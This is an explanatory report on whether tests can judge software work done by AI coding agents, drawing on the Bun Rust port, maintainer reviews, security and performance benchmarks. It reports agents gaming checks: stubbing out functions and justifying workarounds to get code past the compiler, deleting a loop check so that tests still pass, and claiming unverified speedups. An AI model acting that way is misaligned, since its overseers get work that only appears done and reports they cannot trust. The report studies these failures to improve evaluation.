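| Port to another language | The old program | Whether the old behaviour was right |
| Refactor | The version before the change | Whether the new structure is better |
| Upgrade of a library or compiler | The same code with the old version | Whether deliberate changes in the upgrade cause trouble |
| New version of a common feature | Other products that have it | Which one to follow when they disagree |
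| Bug fix | The old version, on inputs the bug doesn't affect | The right answer on the inputs it does affect |
| New feature in an old program | The old version, with the feature unused | Whether the feature works |
| Product unlike any other | None | What the right outputs are |

The delivery company could reasonably have an agent port its invoicing program with very few tests, as long as the old version still runs and the company has kept a year of orders. If it wanted the agent to add a new loyalty discount, it could use the old program only to check that fees for customers without the discount stayed the same. Someone at the company would have to work out the discounted fees.

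## Does success in migrations and refactors follow the test suite?

In May 2026, agents ported Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had a very large test suite and the old program still ran, so this was close to the best case for delegating work on a large codebase.

The main account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he now works for the company, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. Anthropic therefore gains if people think the port went well.

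### How agents ported Bun in 11 days

Sumner chose Rust because of faults in how Bun handled memory. Zig code must release each piece of memory explicitly. Releasing it too early or twice can crash the program, and never releasing it makes the program use more and more memory. Bun was especially prone to these faults because it works alongside a JavaScript engine that cleans up its own memory by different rules. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would misuse it.

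The old code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner planned a mechanical port that turned each Zig file into a Rust file with much the same structure, and left most of the tidying for later. The existing suite could test both versions because its tests were TypeScript programs that ran on Bun like any user's program. Tests written in Zig would have needed porting too, and the port might have introduced the same mistakes into the tests as into the code.

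Before the porting began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of memory had to last. After a trial on three files, the agents ported all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code and two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers did not see the first agent's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent made the corrections. At peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

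The reviewers caught some faults that the compiler had accepted. In one, the new code passed memory to a library that closes connections after a short delay, then freed that memory immediately. The library would have kept using the memory and then freed it a second time.

At this stage none of the new code worked, and the agents still had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. They had been told to get the code to compile, so some of them replaced functions that wouldn't compile with stubs, which do none of the real work. (An agent could make the delivery company's fee function compile in almost any language by having it return 0.) They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the agents had stopped. Writing stubs to get past the compiler is much like special-casing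 to pass tests. The test suite would probably have exposed most of the stubs later, but not those for functions that no test checked.

Once Bun could run test files, the agents repaired failures in batches, first on one machine and then on six combinations of operating system and processor. At first, 972 of roughly 4,200 test files failed. Two days later 23 were still failing, and on 14 May every test passed on all six combinations. Some of the early failures may have come from the test machines, but two reviewers had already reviewed all that code, so the suite seems to have caught many faults they had missed.

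On Linux, Bun's test suite made 1,386,826 assertion calls in 60,624 tests, or about 23 per test. An assertion inside a loop can run thousands of times, so the suite checks fewer separate facts than the number of calls suggests. Sumner gives no coverage figure or mutation score, so his account doesn't show how much of Bun the tests left unchecked.

The port added 1,009,272 lines. Before merging it, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and read a lot of the Rust code alongside the original Zig. The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the codebase would have needed about a year.

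### The tests that changed

Hacker News user xiphias2 looked through the changes and complained that the agents had made failing tests pass by editing them. Sumner replied that the port had changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and that most of the added lines were new tests. It had deleted no test files, switched off no existing tests and removed no assertions from them. Five of the new tests were switched off because they recorded known bugs in the port that nobody had fixed yet. So Sumner merged the port knowing it had faults that the existing suite had missed.

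The port raised the nesting depth in one existing kind of test from 25,000 to 200,000. The test gives a parser (a part of Bun that reads files in a certain format) deeply nested tables and checks that it returns an error message instead of crashing. The Rust parser needs less memory per level, so it read the whole 25,000-level input successfully and the test failed.

The Zig version would also pass the edited test. It couldn't read 25,000 levels, so it would give the expected error at 200,000. The edited test still checks that Bun reports the problem without crashing.

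Another commenter objected to a short pause that had appeared in a test. Others pointed out that the commit message suggested the port was restoring a pause that had been there originally.

In reply to Sumner, xiphias2 was friendlier but would have preferred the test edits in a separate pull request before the port. That would have been much easier to review. Some people in the thread couldn't get GitHub to display the combined change at all, while a reviewer reading 400 lines an hour could have read the 1,453 added and removed lines of test code in under four hours.

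### Two regressions that the suite missed

By July the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Sumner writes that most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One was in Bun's development server, which updates a web page in the browser while a programmer edits the code. In simplified form:

```
// Zig
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected);

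// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

Each line adds a file to the server's record of what to reload, then checks that it went into the right position. In Zig, the whole line runs in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs in the debug builds that programmers use during development, but the compiler removes it from release builds, the faster versions that users get. Removing the line also removed the step that adds the file, so some projects that used the web library React failed with an error after an edit.

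Debug builds worked correctly, so a test could have caught the fault only by running a release build, loading a React page of the right kind and making Bun reload a file. A coverage report from a debug build would not have flagged the line, because it runs in debug builds.

The other regression depended on the size of the project. Bun keeps long filenames in a list that grows one block at a time. Each block held 2,048 names in the Zig version. The Rust version used 64, marked in a comment as a placeholder until a later stage of the port supplied the real number, but that never happened. This lowered the limit on the whole list from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded it. A test project with a few hundred files would never approach that limit, so the suite would have needed either an enormous project or a test of the limit itself to catch the regression.

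The Zig code also had an off-by-one error at the end of this list, which a project could trigger only by filling all 8.4 million places. The agents copied the error, and the lower limit then made it possible for ordinary users to trigger it.

Running the old and new versions on the same projects, as Kling did with scripts in Ladybird, could have exposed both regressions if the comparison had used release builds and included a big enough project. Sumner describes no such comparison before the merge.

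### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, replied to Sumner's account the day after it appeared, in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He argues that the case for shipping a million unreviewed lines depends on the test suite being good enough to catch everything, and he asks why, if it was, the Zig version had so many annoying bugs.

His premise is right. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that no longer occur in version 1.4, and the suite had caught none of them. But a port can preserve a program's behaviour, faults included, so showing that it does takes different evidence from showing that it has no faults. A port of the delivery company's fee function that still charges 6 for a parcel of 20.5 has preserved the function's behaviour. Because the fault was already in the original, the suite's failure to catch it is not evidence against the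 port.

Kelley's objection is stronger for new faults. If no test tries a weight of 20.5, the suite will also pass a port that crashes on that parcel. Bun's port had a very similar fault. When a certain kind of text file ended with an odd byte left over, the Zig version ignored the byte and the Rust version crashed. The suite missed the crash because it had never tested that case.

Sumner's argument for merging relied on the reviewing agents and Rust's compiler as well as the test suite. The compiler checks every line for certain memory faults, whether or not a test runs it. About 4% of the Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of those checks. The compiler accepted the four regressions that Sumner explains because they were mistakes in logic. Rust did limit the harm from the filename fault by stopping the program where the old Mac and Linux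 builds would have written past the end of the list.

Kelley thinks the main way to remove bugs is to spend engineering time finding them, and he names TigerBeetle, another Zig project, as one that does. Sumner writes that Bun's team fuzzed the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley writes that the team told him they weren't fuzzing anything.

The 19 known regressions amount to about one for every 28,000 lines of the old code. That is a good result for 11 days' work, and it supports the claim that a strong test suite can preserve most of a program's behaviour. But it gives little reason to think the port was ready for release on the day the tests passed, and Sumner says he wasn't confident enough to release it then.

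The team checked its next port against more than a test suite. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduced a type checker, which finds certain mistakes in TypeScript code before the code runs. It is a port of Microsoft's checker and passes all 51,210 conformance tests, but Sumner writes that conformance tests "aren't enough" for a project this complex. The team therefore took 72 popular open-source projects, deliberately broke their settings, and compared the two checkers' output, requiring every error to match in file, line, column and error code. The team probably broke the settings to produce more errors to compare, since two checkers agreeing that a correct project has no errors shows little. One project produced 596 errors, with no mismatches.

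### From the merge to the release

The port took 11 days, and the release took another 14 weeks. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found that the project was still taking a lot of work in July, when the number of open pull requests from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 on the 9th to 2,475 on the 27th. Lockwood suspects that the true cost was far above $165,000, though his figure of nearly $800,000 assumes that spending continued at $10,000 a day. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a long-time user, counted more than 5,000 open pull requests just before the release and noted several missed release dates.

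These figures show how much work was waiting, but not how much of it the port had caused. *Bun 1.4*, the release notes of 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), reports fixes for over 2,900 issues, many new features and 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js, the older runtime that Bun imitates. A port alone would have needed little of this. Agents can also open pull requests much faster than people can judge them, so a long queue may be due more to slow reviewing than to faults.

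Anthropic's Claude Code had already been running on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, checked his own copy and found the names of 563 Rust source files inside it. Millions of people run Claude Code, which makes this a large trial, but they all use the same parts of Bun, so it doesn't test the rest.

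Prisma, a company that makes database software, tested the Rust version on failures it had already run into. On the last Zig release, one script's memory use passed 900 mebibytes after about 96 rounds. On a preview of the Rust version, it levelled off at about 118 mebibytes over 4,096 rounds. A group of database connections that used to lock up after a pause also recovered. This is better evidence than a general impression because the same script ran on both versions. But Prisma chose these two faults because the old version had them, and testing them could not reveal new faults elsewhere.

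### Which later faults came from the port?

In September, Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 listed 202 fixed issues, at least 15 of them labelled as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a timeout of four seconds or less ended too early, and some downloads could lose their last part. It isn't clear from the notes which regressions came from the port, and version 1.4 changed much else, so the 15 shouldn't all be added to the 19 known in July.

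| Fault | Where it appeared | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Hot reloading broke in some React projects | Before 1.4 | The port |
| A file command refused to delete a folder and its contents | 1.4.0 | A deliberate change to match Node.js |
| Turning an array that contains itself into text caused an error | 1.4.0 | Probably the JavaScript engine, which the agents didn't port |
| Some bundled programs failed to load | 1.4.1 | Work after the release |
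| Some Google Cloud libraries fail | 1.4, still open in late October | The port or a separate rewrite |

One regression began as a planned change to the folder command. Jarred and colleagues had announced that Bun would no longer accept an option for deleting everything in a folder, since Node.js had removed it too. Some popular packages still used the option, and Bun 1.4.1 restored it. The developers couldn't have used the test suite to decide whether to keep the option, because they had changed what they wanted the program to do.

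The Google Cloud fault is harder to assign. In *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, Allam (2026) describes how Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies, moved to Bun 1.4.4. Allam warns customers that a regression in Bun's code for HTTP/2, a protocol for web connections, affects some Google Cloud software, and advises them to stay on the old version until someone fixes it. The fault could come from the migration, but Jarred and colleagues mark the HTTP/2 code as "rewritten" in 1.4, apparently as a separate project, so it could also come from that rewrite.

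The same problem affects the improvements. Trigger.dev's containers used 41% less memory after the move, but Allam's baseline was Bun 1.3.3 with Node.js running beside it, so removing Node.js and several months of other work on Bun both contributed. Kelley likewise objects that Sumner credits the rewrite with file size reductions that came from engineering the team could have done in Zig.

### A faster version with a hidden leak

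After the port, Bun's developers went back to improving existing code, and one of these changes shows how a refactor can go wrong without changing any results. Bun's AsyncLocalStorage feature lets code look up information about the request it is handling, such as which customer sent it. Version 1.4.1 made this about twice as fast, and programs were supposed to behave as before.

According to Bun's release notes for version 1.4.2, version 1.4.1 introduced a memory leak in the same feature. The new, faster code probably caused it. If a program stopped using a request's information and then set a one-hour timer, Bun kept the information in memory for the whole hour. Lookups still returned the right values, so a test that checked those values would pass. Bun already had many tests for memory leaks, but none caught this one.

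Version 1.4.1 also introduced the fault that stopped some bundled programs from loading. Bun's bundler sometimes renames variables to avoid clashes, and it had begun to give one variable the name of another in the same block. This usually caused an error, but in some cases the bundled program ran and calculated wrong values, which is worse because its users might not notice. The developers added a test for the fault when they fixed it.

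It isn't clear from the notes whether agents wrote either change, but they quite likely did, since Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying in August that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Both faults reached users despite the test suite that the port had relied on, which suggests that the suite's value doesn't depend only on its size. Tests for a mechanical port have to show that existing features still work, while tests for an optimisation also have to measure whatever the new design puts at risk, which may be something nobody needed to measure before.

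### Why successful ports are a poor sample

Bun and Ladybird both had strong test suites, and in both cases agents produced working ports in about two weeks. These successes alone don't show that the tests made the difference. Suppose teams attempt 100 ports, choose well-tested codebases for 80 of them, and succeed 75% of the time regardless of the tests. They would end up with 75 successful ports, 60 of them in well-tested codebases. Anyone who looked only at the successes would find good tests behind 80% of them, even though the tests had no effect.

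People do choose work that tests already cover. Kling started with the part of Ladybird's engine that a conformance suite covered well, and Sumner planned his port around a suite he could reuse. Failed attempts are also less likely to become public. Sumner planned to spend a week testing whether the model could do the port, and at first he didn't expect it to work. If it had failed, he might not have written about it.

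Judging each port by its own tests can create the opposite error. If 30% of ports are wrong and correct ports always pass, a suite that catches 80% of the wrong ones will pass 76% of all ports, while a suite that catches only 30% of them will pass 91%. The badly tested codebases would appear to have the higher success rate. A port can also pass because some tests no longer run, for example if a new build system doesn't find one of the test folders. Anyone comparing migrations should check that the same tests still run and that coverage hasn't fallen.

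A few cases don't fit the pattern that good tests go with good results. In xiphias2's thread, the developer of a project called tsz wrote that it passed 100% of its tests and still had "a ton of bugs". The version of `make` that agents wrote for Shafique and colleagues is another, but agents also wrote its tests, so it is weaker evidence about suites that people have built up over years.

エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's log, describes moving two small projects from Bun 1.3.14 to 1.4.4. The projects had few tests, so the developer checked them mostly by starting the programs and sending them requests. Four things broke, all because of deliberate changes listed in the release notes, and none needed new logic to fix.

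Three of the four were easy to fix once the developer had found them. A function had disappeared, text from another program had lost its memory address, and a settings file needed quotation marks. The fourth could easily have gone unnoticed. Reading from a data stream used to return everything that had arrived but now returned one piece at a time, so code that read only once would carry on with part of its data and report no error. A person could manage this upgrade without many tests because the projects were small and the release notes listed the changes. Finding every affected read would have been much harder in a system with hundreds of them.

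### Hiding tests at random

Researchers could separate the effect of tests from the effect of the codebase by taking well-tested programs and hiding some of their tests at random. Agents would port each program with the full suite, with half of it and with none. In some runs, they could also execute the old program and compare its output with the new version's. Because every program would appear in every group, a difference in results between groups couldn't come from easy programs having better tests.

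The researchers would withhold some tests from every agent. They would also run release builds of the old and new versions on fresh inputs, including very large ones. People would then decide which differences were regressions. If an agent gave up or a port never worked, the researchers would count that as a failure instead of leaving it out of the results.

At Bun's known rate, a port produces about 3.5 regressions per 100,000 lines of old code. If hiding half the tests doubled that rate, comparing two groups of ports, with about 600,000 lines in each group, would usually reveal the difference. At Bun's cost per line, the model's work would cost roughly $185,000 per group. Spreading the lines over many programs would be better than using one large program, since regressions in the same program may share a cause.

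The same design would work for refactors, with the version before the change as the old program. Those trials should measure memory and speed as well as output, because comparing output alone could miss faults like the AsyncLocalStorage leak.

If regressions rose steeply with fewer tests, even when agents could run the old program, existing tests would limit which codebases a team could safely give to agents. If access to the old program prevented most of the added regressions, a team with few tests could port its code about as safely as Bun's developers did. If a stronger model introduced few regressions in every group, the choice of agent would matter more than test coverage or access to the old program.

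## Which work can tests not judge?

Bun's large test suite missed the memory leak in AsyncLocalStorage, but a developer who suspected the leak could have written a test for it. The same is true of many faults that tests miss. Others are harder to test for, such as a bug that appears in one run out of thousands, or code that works but that the next person will struggle to change.

### Features that nobody has fully described

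Suppose the delivery company asks an agent to give regular customers a 10% discount. For a parcel with a fee of 25 and a December surcharge of 5, the customer pays 27 if the discount covers the surcharge and 27.50 if it doesn't. The request doesn't specify which, and the old program has no discount to compare with. The agent will choose one reading, perhaps without mentioning it, and write a test that passes under that reading.

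Someone has to write down the intended behaviour, and a team can check that description for gaps before relying on it. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark in which agents take seven open-source projects through 98 pieces of work taken from the projects' histories. An agent drafted each specification from the finished code. People then had a strong agent attempt the work using only the specification, looked at the tests it failed, and added any details it could not have guessed. They revised 71% of the specifications at least once. About 30% of the revisions corrected or added requirements, and the rest removed hints about the solution or the tests.

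The researchers estimate that a person would typically need two to four hours to write such a specification and one to three days to write the code, so delegating the code could still save most of the time. But the researchers could consult the finished code whenever they were unsure, which a company with a new idea can't do. The company could instead give the same request to several agents separately and compare the results. The request is ambiguous if one agent's program charges 27 and another's charges 27.50, but even if they all charge 27, the agents may have misread the request in the same way.

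### What maintainers turn down

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, which the projects had merged years earlier. They did not know whether an agent or a person had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

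Even on this scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Poor structure explains only part of the gap. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and those are ordinary false passes. They rejected others for wordy code or ignoring the project's conventions. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

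The patches were also small; the human versions changed about 17 lines on average. In an earlier trial with changes of more than 500 lines, METR (2025) found that an agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

Deng and colleagues describe one such patch. Nushell is a command shell with its own programming language, in which `break` leaves a loop. A `break` outside any loop is a mistake, and the agent had to make the compiler report it. The compiler had a function for this, `is_in_loop()`. Nushell's developers called it where the compiler handles `break` and made an exception for one known false alarm. The agent instead deleted the function and switched off the error for every block of code.

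The tests still passed because another part of the compiler happened to catch the same mistake. But the specification required the error to come from the place where the agent had removed the check. The next developer who needs to know whether code is inside a loop will also have to write the function again.

In another Nushell patch that passed its tests, the agent replaced a structured description of a type with plain text, which other code can't easily interpret. Tests do catch some structural mistakes. When an agent working on Apache Dubbo, a Java framework, put a sensible check in the wrong step of a chain, three existing tests failed.

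These are hand-picked examples, so they don't show how common such patches are. In the benchmark's main result, models scored over 80% on isolated tasks, but the best score was 38% when agents had to build on their own earlier code. This suggests that something goes wrong as work accumulates, but poor structure may not be the main reason. When Deng and colleagues had a model trace the failures of Claude Opus 4.6, it attributed about 57% of them to mistakes in logic.

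### Turning standards into checks

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to automate the checks that maintainers make. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks with grading rules written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. Some rules limit which files a patch may change or how many lines it may add. Another requires the agent's new tests to fail on the old code. An AI model judges style by comparing the patch with a written standard.

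One task was to print all warnings through a new function called `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote longer warnings in the second of these ways:

```cpp
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the output gives the same result for both. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will send only its first line there.

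The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which is far more than most changes are worth. But a team could write a rule like this once and apply it to every later change.

The developer in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* used much cheaper rules. One did not allow the code that calls outside services to import anything from the layer above it. The agent broke the dependency rules a few times and corrected itself after reading the error messages. Such rules can check only imports, file names and folders, so they would not detect two functions that do the same job. As a side effect, limits on length led the agent to split web components into smaller and smaller pieces, which then had to pass long lists of values to one another.

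An AI review of the dashboard's design found more serious problems, such as login code placed where someone adding a new page might overlook it. A second run found a problem the first had missed. The review is useful for suggestions, but a single run that finds no problems is weak evidence that a design is sound.

### Security

Most functional tests check what a program does for an ordinary user, but an attacker looks for inputs that nobody expected. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task described only the features the code needed. Hidden functional tests checked those features, and hidden security tests replayed the attacks.

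In one task, an agent running the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports uploaded files in YAML, a text format for structured data. The default YAML reader creates objects of the Java classes named in the file, which can allow an attacker to run code on the server. The agent used that reader and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe reader and passed both sets of tests.

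Across six agents, 73.6% to 91.3% of solutions passed the functional tests, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security tests on only 25.1% of tasks. Every task contained a known trap and the researchers preferred difficult tasks, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of ordinary changes are insecure.

The type of flaw made a large difference. Agents produced working, secure solutions in 34.3% of attempts at tasks about memory safety, but in only 0.7% of attempts at those about exposing private information. A careful programmer checks the bounds of an array without being asked, but the company decides which customers may see which invoices, and the agent may have no way to infer that decision.

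*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. It compares 37,623 pull requests by agents and people, and finds that agents' code was less likely to contain a "security smell", such as a password written directly into the code (odds ratio 0.63). The two results are compatible because a tool can recognise a password in code by its pattern, but a missing permission check leaves no such pattern.

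Asking for secure code helps, but how much varies between studies. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for it, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by 1.1 points. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study of four other models, in which a similar reminder added 1 to 8 points on tasks in real codebases. Having the model list possible attacks before it wrote any code raised the share of working, secure answers to between 43% and 49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, at four to five times the computing cost. Checkmarx, which sells security software, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests.

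A second model might help further, since 44% of the tasks in the benchmark had at least one of the six agents succeed. However, models cannot yet reliably find and repair flaws. In *SecProbe* (2026), which tests this skill on 353 tasks, no agent fully succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

Tests can judge some of a program's security, because a recorded attack can be rerun as a test. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) explains that a failed security test guarantees that a vulnerability exists, but no set of tests can cover every malicious input. Fuzzing tries many more inputs and works well for memory faults, which tools can recognise without knowing the program's purpose. It could also find privacy faults if someone first specified who may see which data. For example, the delivery company could log in as one customer, request thousands of random invoices, and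 treat any invoice belonging to someone else as a failure.

### Speed and memory

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examine 1,262 fixes that agents proposed for slow or wasteful code. Only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark. The researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes that included some change to the tests. Eighteen achieved the claimed improvement, three improved less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered.

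Cal.com, an open-source calendar tool, received one of the more careful fixes. The agent Devin reported that it had cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and it added a test that failed if the calculation took more than 2 seconds. A maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second and merged the change about an hour after it arrived. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. If the 70 milliseconds was right, the code could become 14 times slower and still pass the test, even with the 1-second limit.

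A tighter limit would cause false alarms, because a program's running time varies between runs. Qi and colleagues cite research in which the order of a program's parts in memory changed its speed enough to turn an apparent speedup into a slowdown. Another team, using rented cloud machines, could detect a 10% slowdown only by running both versions of a program on the same machine in random order.

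Smaller slowdowns take more runs to detect. If individual timings have a standard deviation of 5%, about five runs of each version will usually reveal a 10% slowdown, but detecting a 2% slowdown takes about 100. A team can therefore put a loose time limit in its test suite to catch severe slowdowns and compare the old and new versions overnight to catch smaller ones. Both methods still require someone to choose a realistic workload, because a ten-second benchmark won't reveal a leak that lasts as long as a one-hour timer.

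### Faults that depend on timing

Suppose two workers create invoices at the same moment. Each reads the last invoice number, 41, and writes 42, so two customers get the same number. The workers' reads and writes can interleave in six orders, and four of them produce the duplicate. In practice the steps take microseconds and rarely overlap, so a test might fail once in 1,000 runs. At that rate, a team that runs the test three times has a 99.7% chance of seeing it pass every time.

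When such a test does fail, people may treat it as faulty. Deng and colleagues ran their test suites three times and removed any test whose results varied. They list timing faults in the code among the common causes of this variation. A benchmark needs repeatable results, but removing these tests means its scores provide little evidence about timing faults.

A model checker works through the possible orders in which a program's steps can run, instead of waiting for a bad one to occur. *CONCUR* (2026) uses one to judge programs that AI models wrote for 43 textbook problems. When people checked the faults it reported, 92% were real. But the number of orders grows quickly with the size of the program. Two workers with ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders, and three have about 5.5 trillion. Model checkers skip orders that can't make a difference, but they still can't handle large programs.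 *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026), which tests an agent that repairs timing faults, leaves out programs that its model checker couldn't handle.

Teams can also avoid the problem by having the database hand out invoice numbers one at a time, so the two workers can't get the same one. A simple rule can then forbid code that chooses its own numbers.

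Formal proof goes further than model checking because it can cover every input as well as every order of events. But it covers only the statement somebody chose to prove. A proof that the fee function charges 2 for each unit of weight over 20 would be valid, but the company would still undercharge for a parcel of 20.5. Some proofs in the Zstd experiment were circular, so a person has to read the statement even if a computer checks the proof.

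### Reviewers miss things too

Human reviewers also accept fixes that don't help, so it would be unfair to hold these checks to a higher standard. Maintainers merged all 30 of the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran, including the nine that brought no gain. The acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70% as an agent built up a record of merged work in a project, and fixes with tests were no more likely to be accepted than fixes without them.

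In METR's study, maintainers rejected 32% of human-written patches that their own projects had once merged. They reviewed the patches without the usual automatic checks, and the projects' standards may have changed since the merges. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

Rejections outside such a study are even harder to interpret. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examines 306 rejected fixes and finds that the most common reasons concerned relevance. In 17.3% of cases, the pull request had been inactive for a long time. A company's merge rate is therefore a flawed measure of its agents' quality, because it partly depends on how busy the reviewers are.

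### An internal script and a payment system

None of these checks catches everything, so a team has to decide how many faults it can tolerate. Suppose 8% of an agent's changes that pass the tests are wrong, which is near the low end of the benchmark estimates. Suppose also that reviews cost $100 each and catch half of the wrong changes.

The delivery company has a script that emails weekly parcel counts to its managers. A wrong count costs about $100, since someone notices and runs the script again. Reviewing a change to the script saves an average of $4 (8% × 50% × $100), which is less than the $100 the review costs. A fault in the payment system might overcharge 10,000 customers and cost $50,000 to fix, at $5 each. Reviewing a change there saves an average of $2,000. On these figures, review saves more than it costs when a fault would cost more than $2,500.

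The company could also reduce the cost of mistakes by releasing each new version of the payment system to 1% of customers first. A fault would then affect 100 people and cost $500, provided someone noticed it before the full release.

Undoing a code change is usually easy. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that developers reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for people's. But reverting the code doesn't refund customers who were overcharged, and leaked card numbers can't be made secret again.

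For the worst errors, no practical record of success is long enough to show that the risk is acceptable. Suppose a leak of card numbers would cost the company $10 million. To keep the expected loss below $100 per change, the company would need each change to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak. By the 3/N rule, it would need 300,000 changes without a leak to be 95% confident of that. It would do better to keep card numbers out of reach of any code the agent can change, for example by leaving them with a specialist payment company. The agent could then work on the rest of the invoicing program with ordinary checks.

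### A trial without human reviewers

A company could test whether automatic checks can replace human review by randomly splitting agents' changes that pass the existing tests into two equal groups. Human reviewers would check one group, and the other would go through design rules, speed comparisons, security tests and an AI review. If 2% of changes caused a serious problem after human review, about 1,140 changes in each group would usually be enough to detect a rate of 4% after the automatic checks. The company should start with code where mistakes are easy to undo.

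Researchers wouldn't learn much about maintainability from individual changes, because both groups of changes would end up in the same codebase. They could instead make two copies of a project and give agents the same long series of requests in each. Maintainers would decide what to merge in one copy, and automatic checks would decide in the other. Fresh agents would then attempt the same final tasks in both copies, and the researchers would compare how many tasks the agents completed, how many files they had to change, and how much they broke.

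Security specialists could attack both copies without knowing which was which. The researchers should also plant some faults, including violations of unwritten rules, to measure what the reviewers and the automatic checks each missed. They would have to repeat the comparison on many projects and continue it for at least a year, because poor structure causes few problems until someone needs to change the code.
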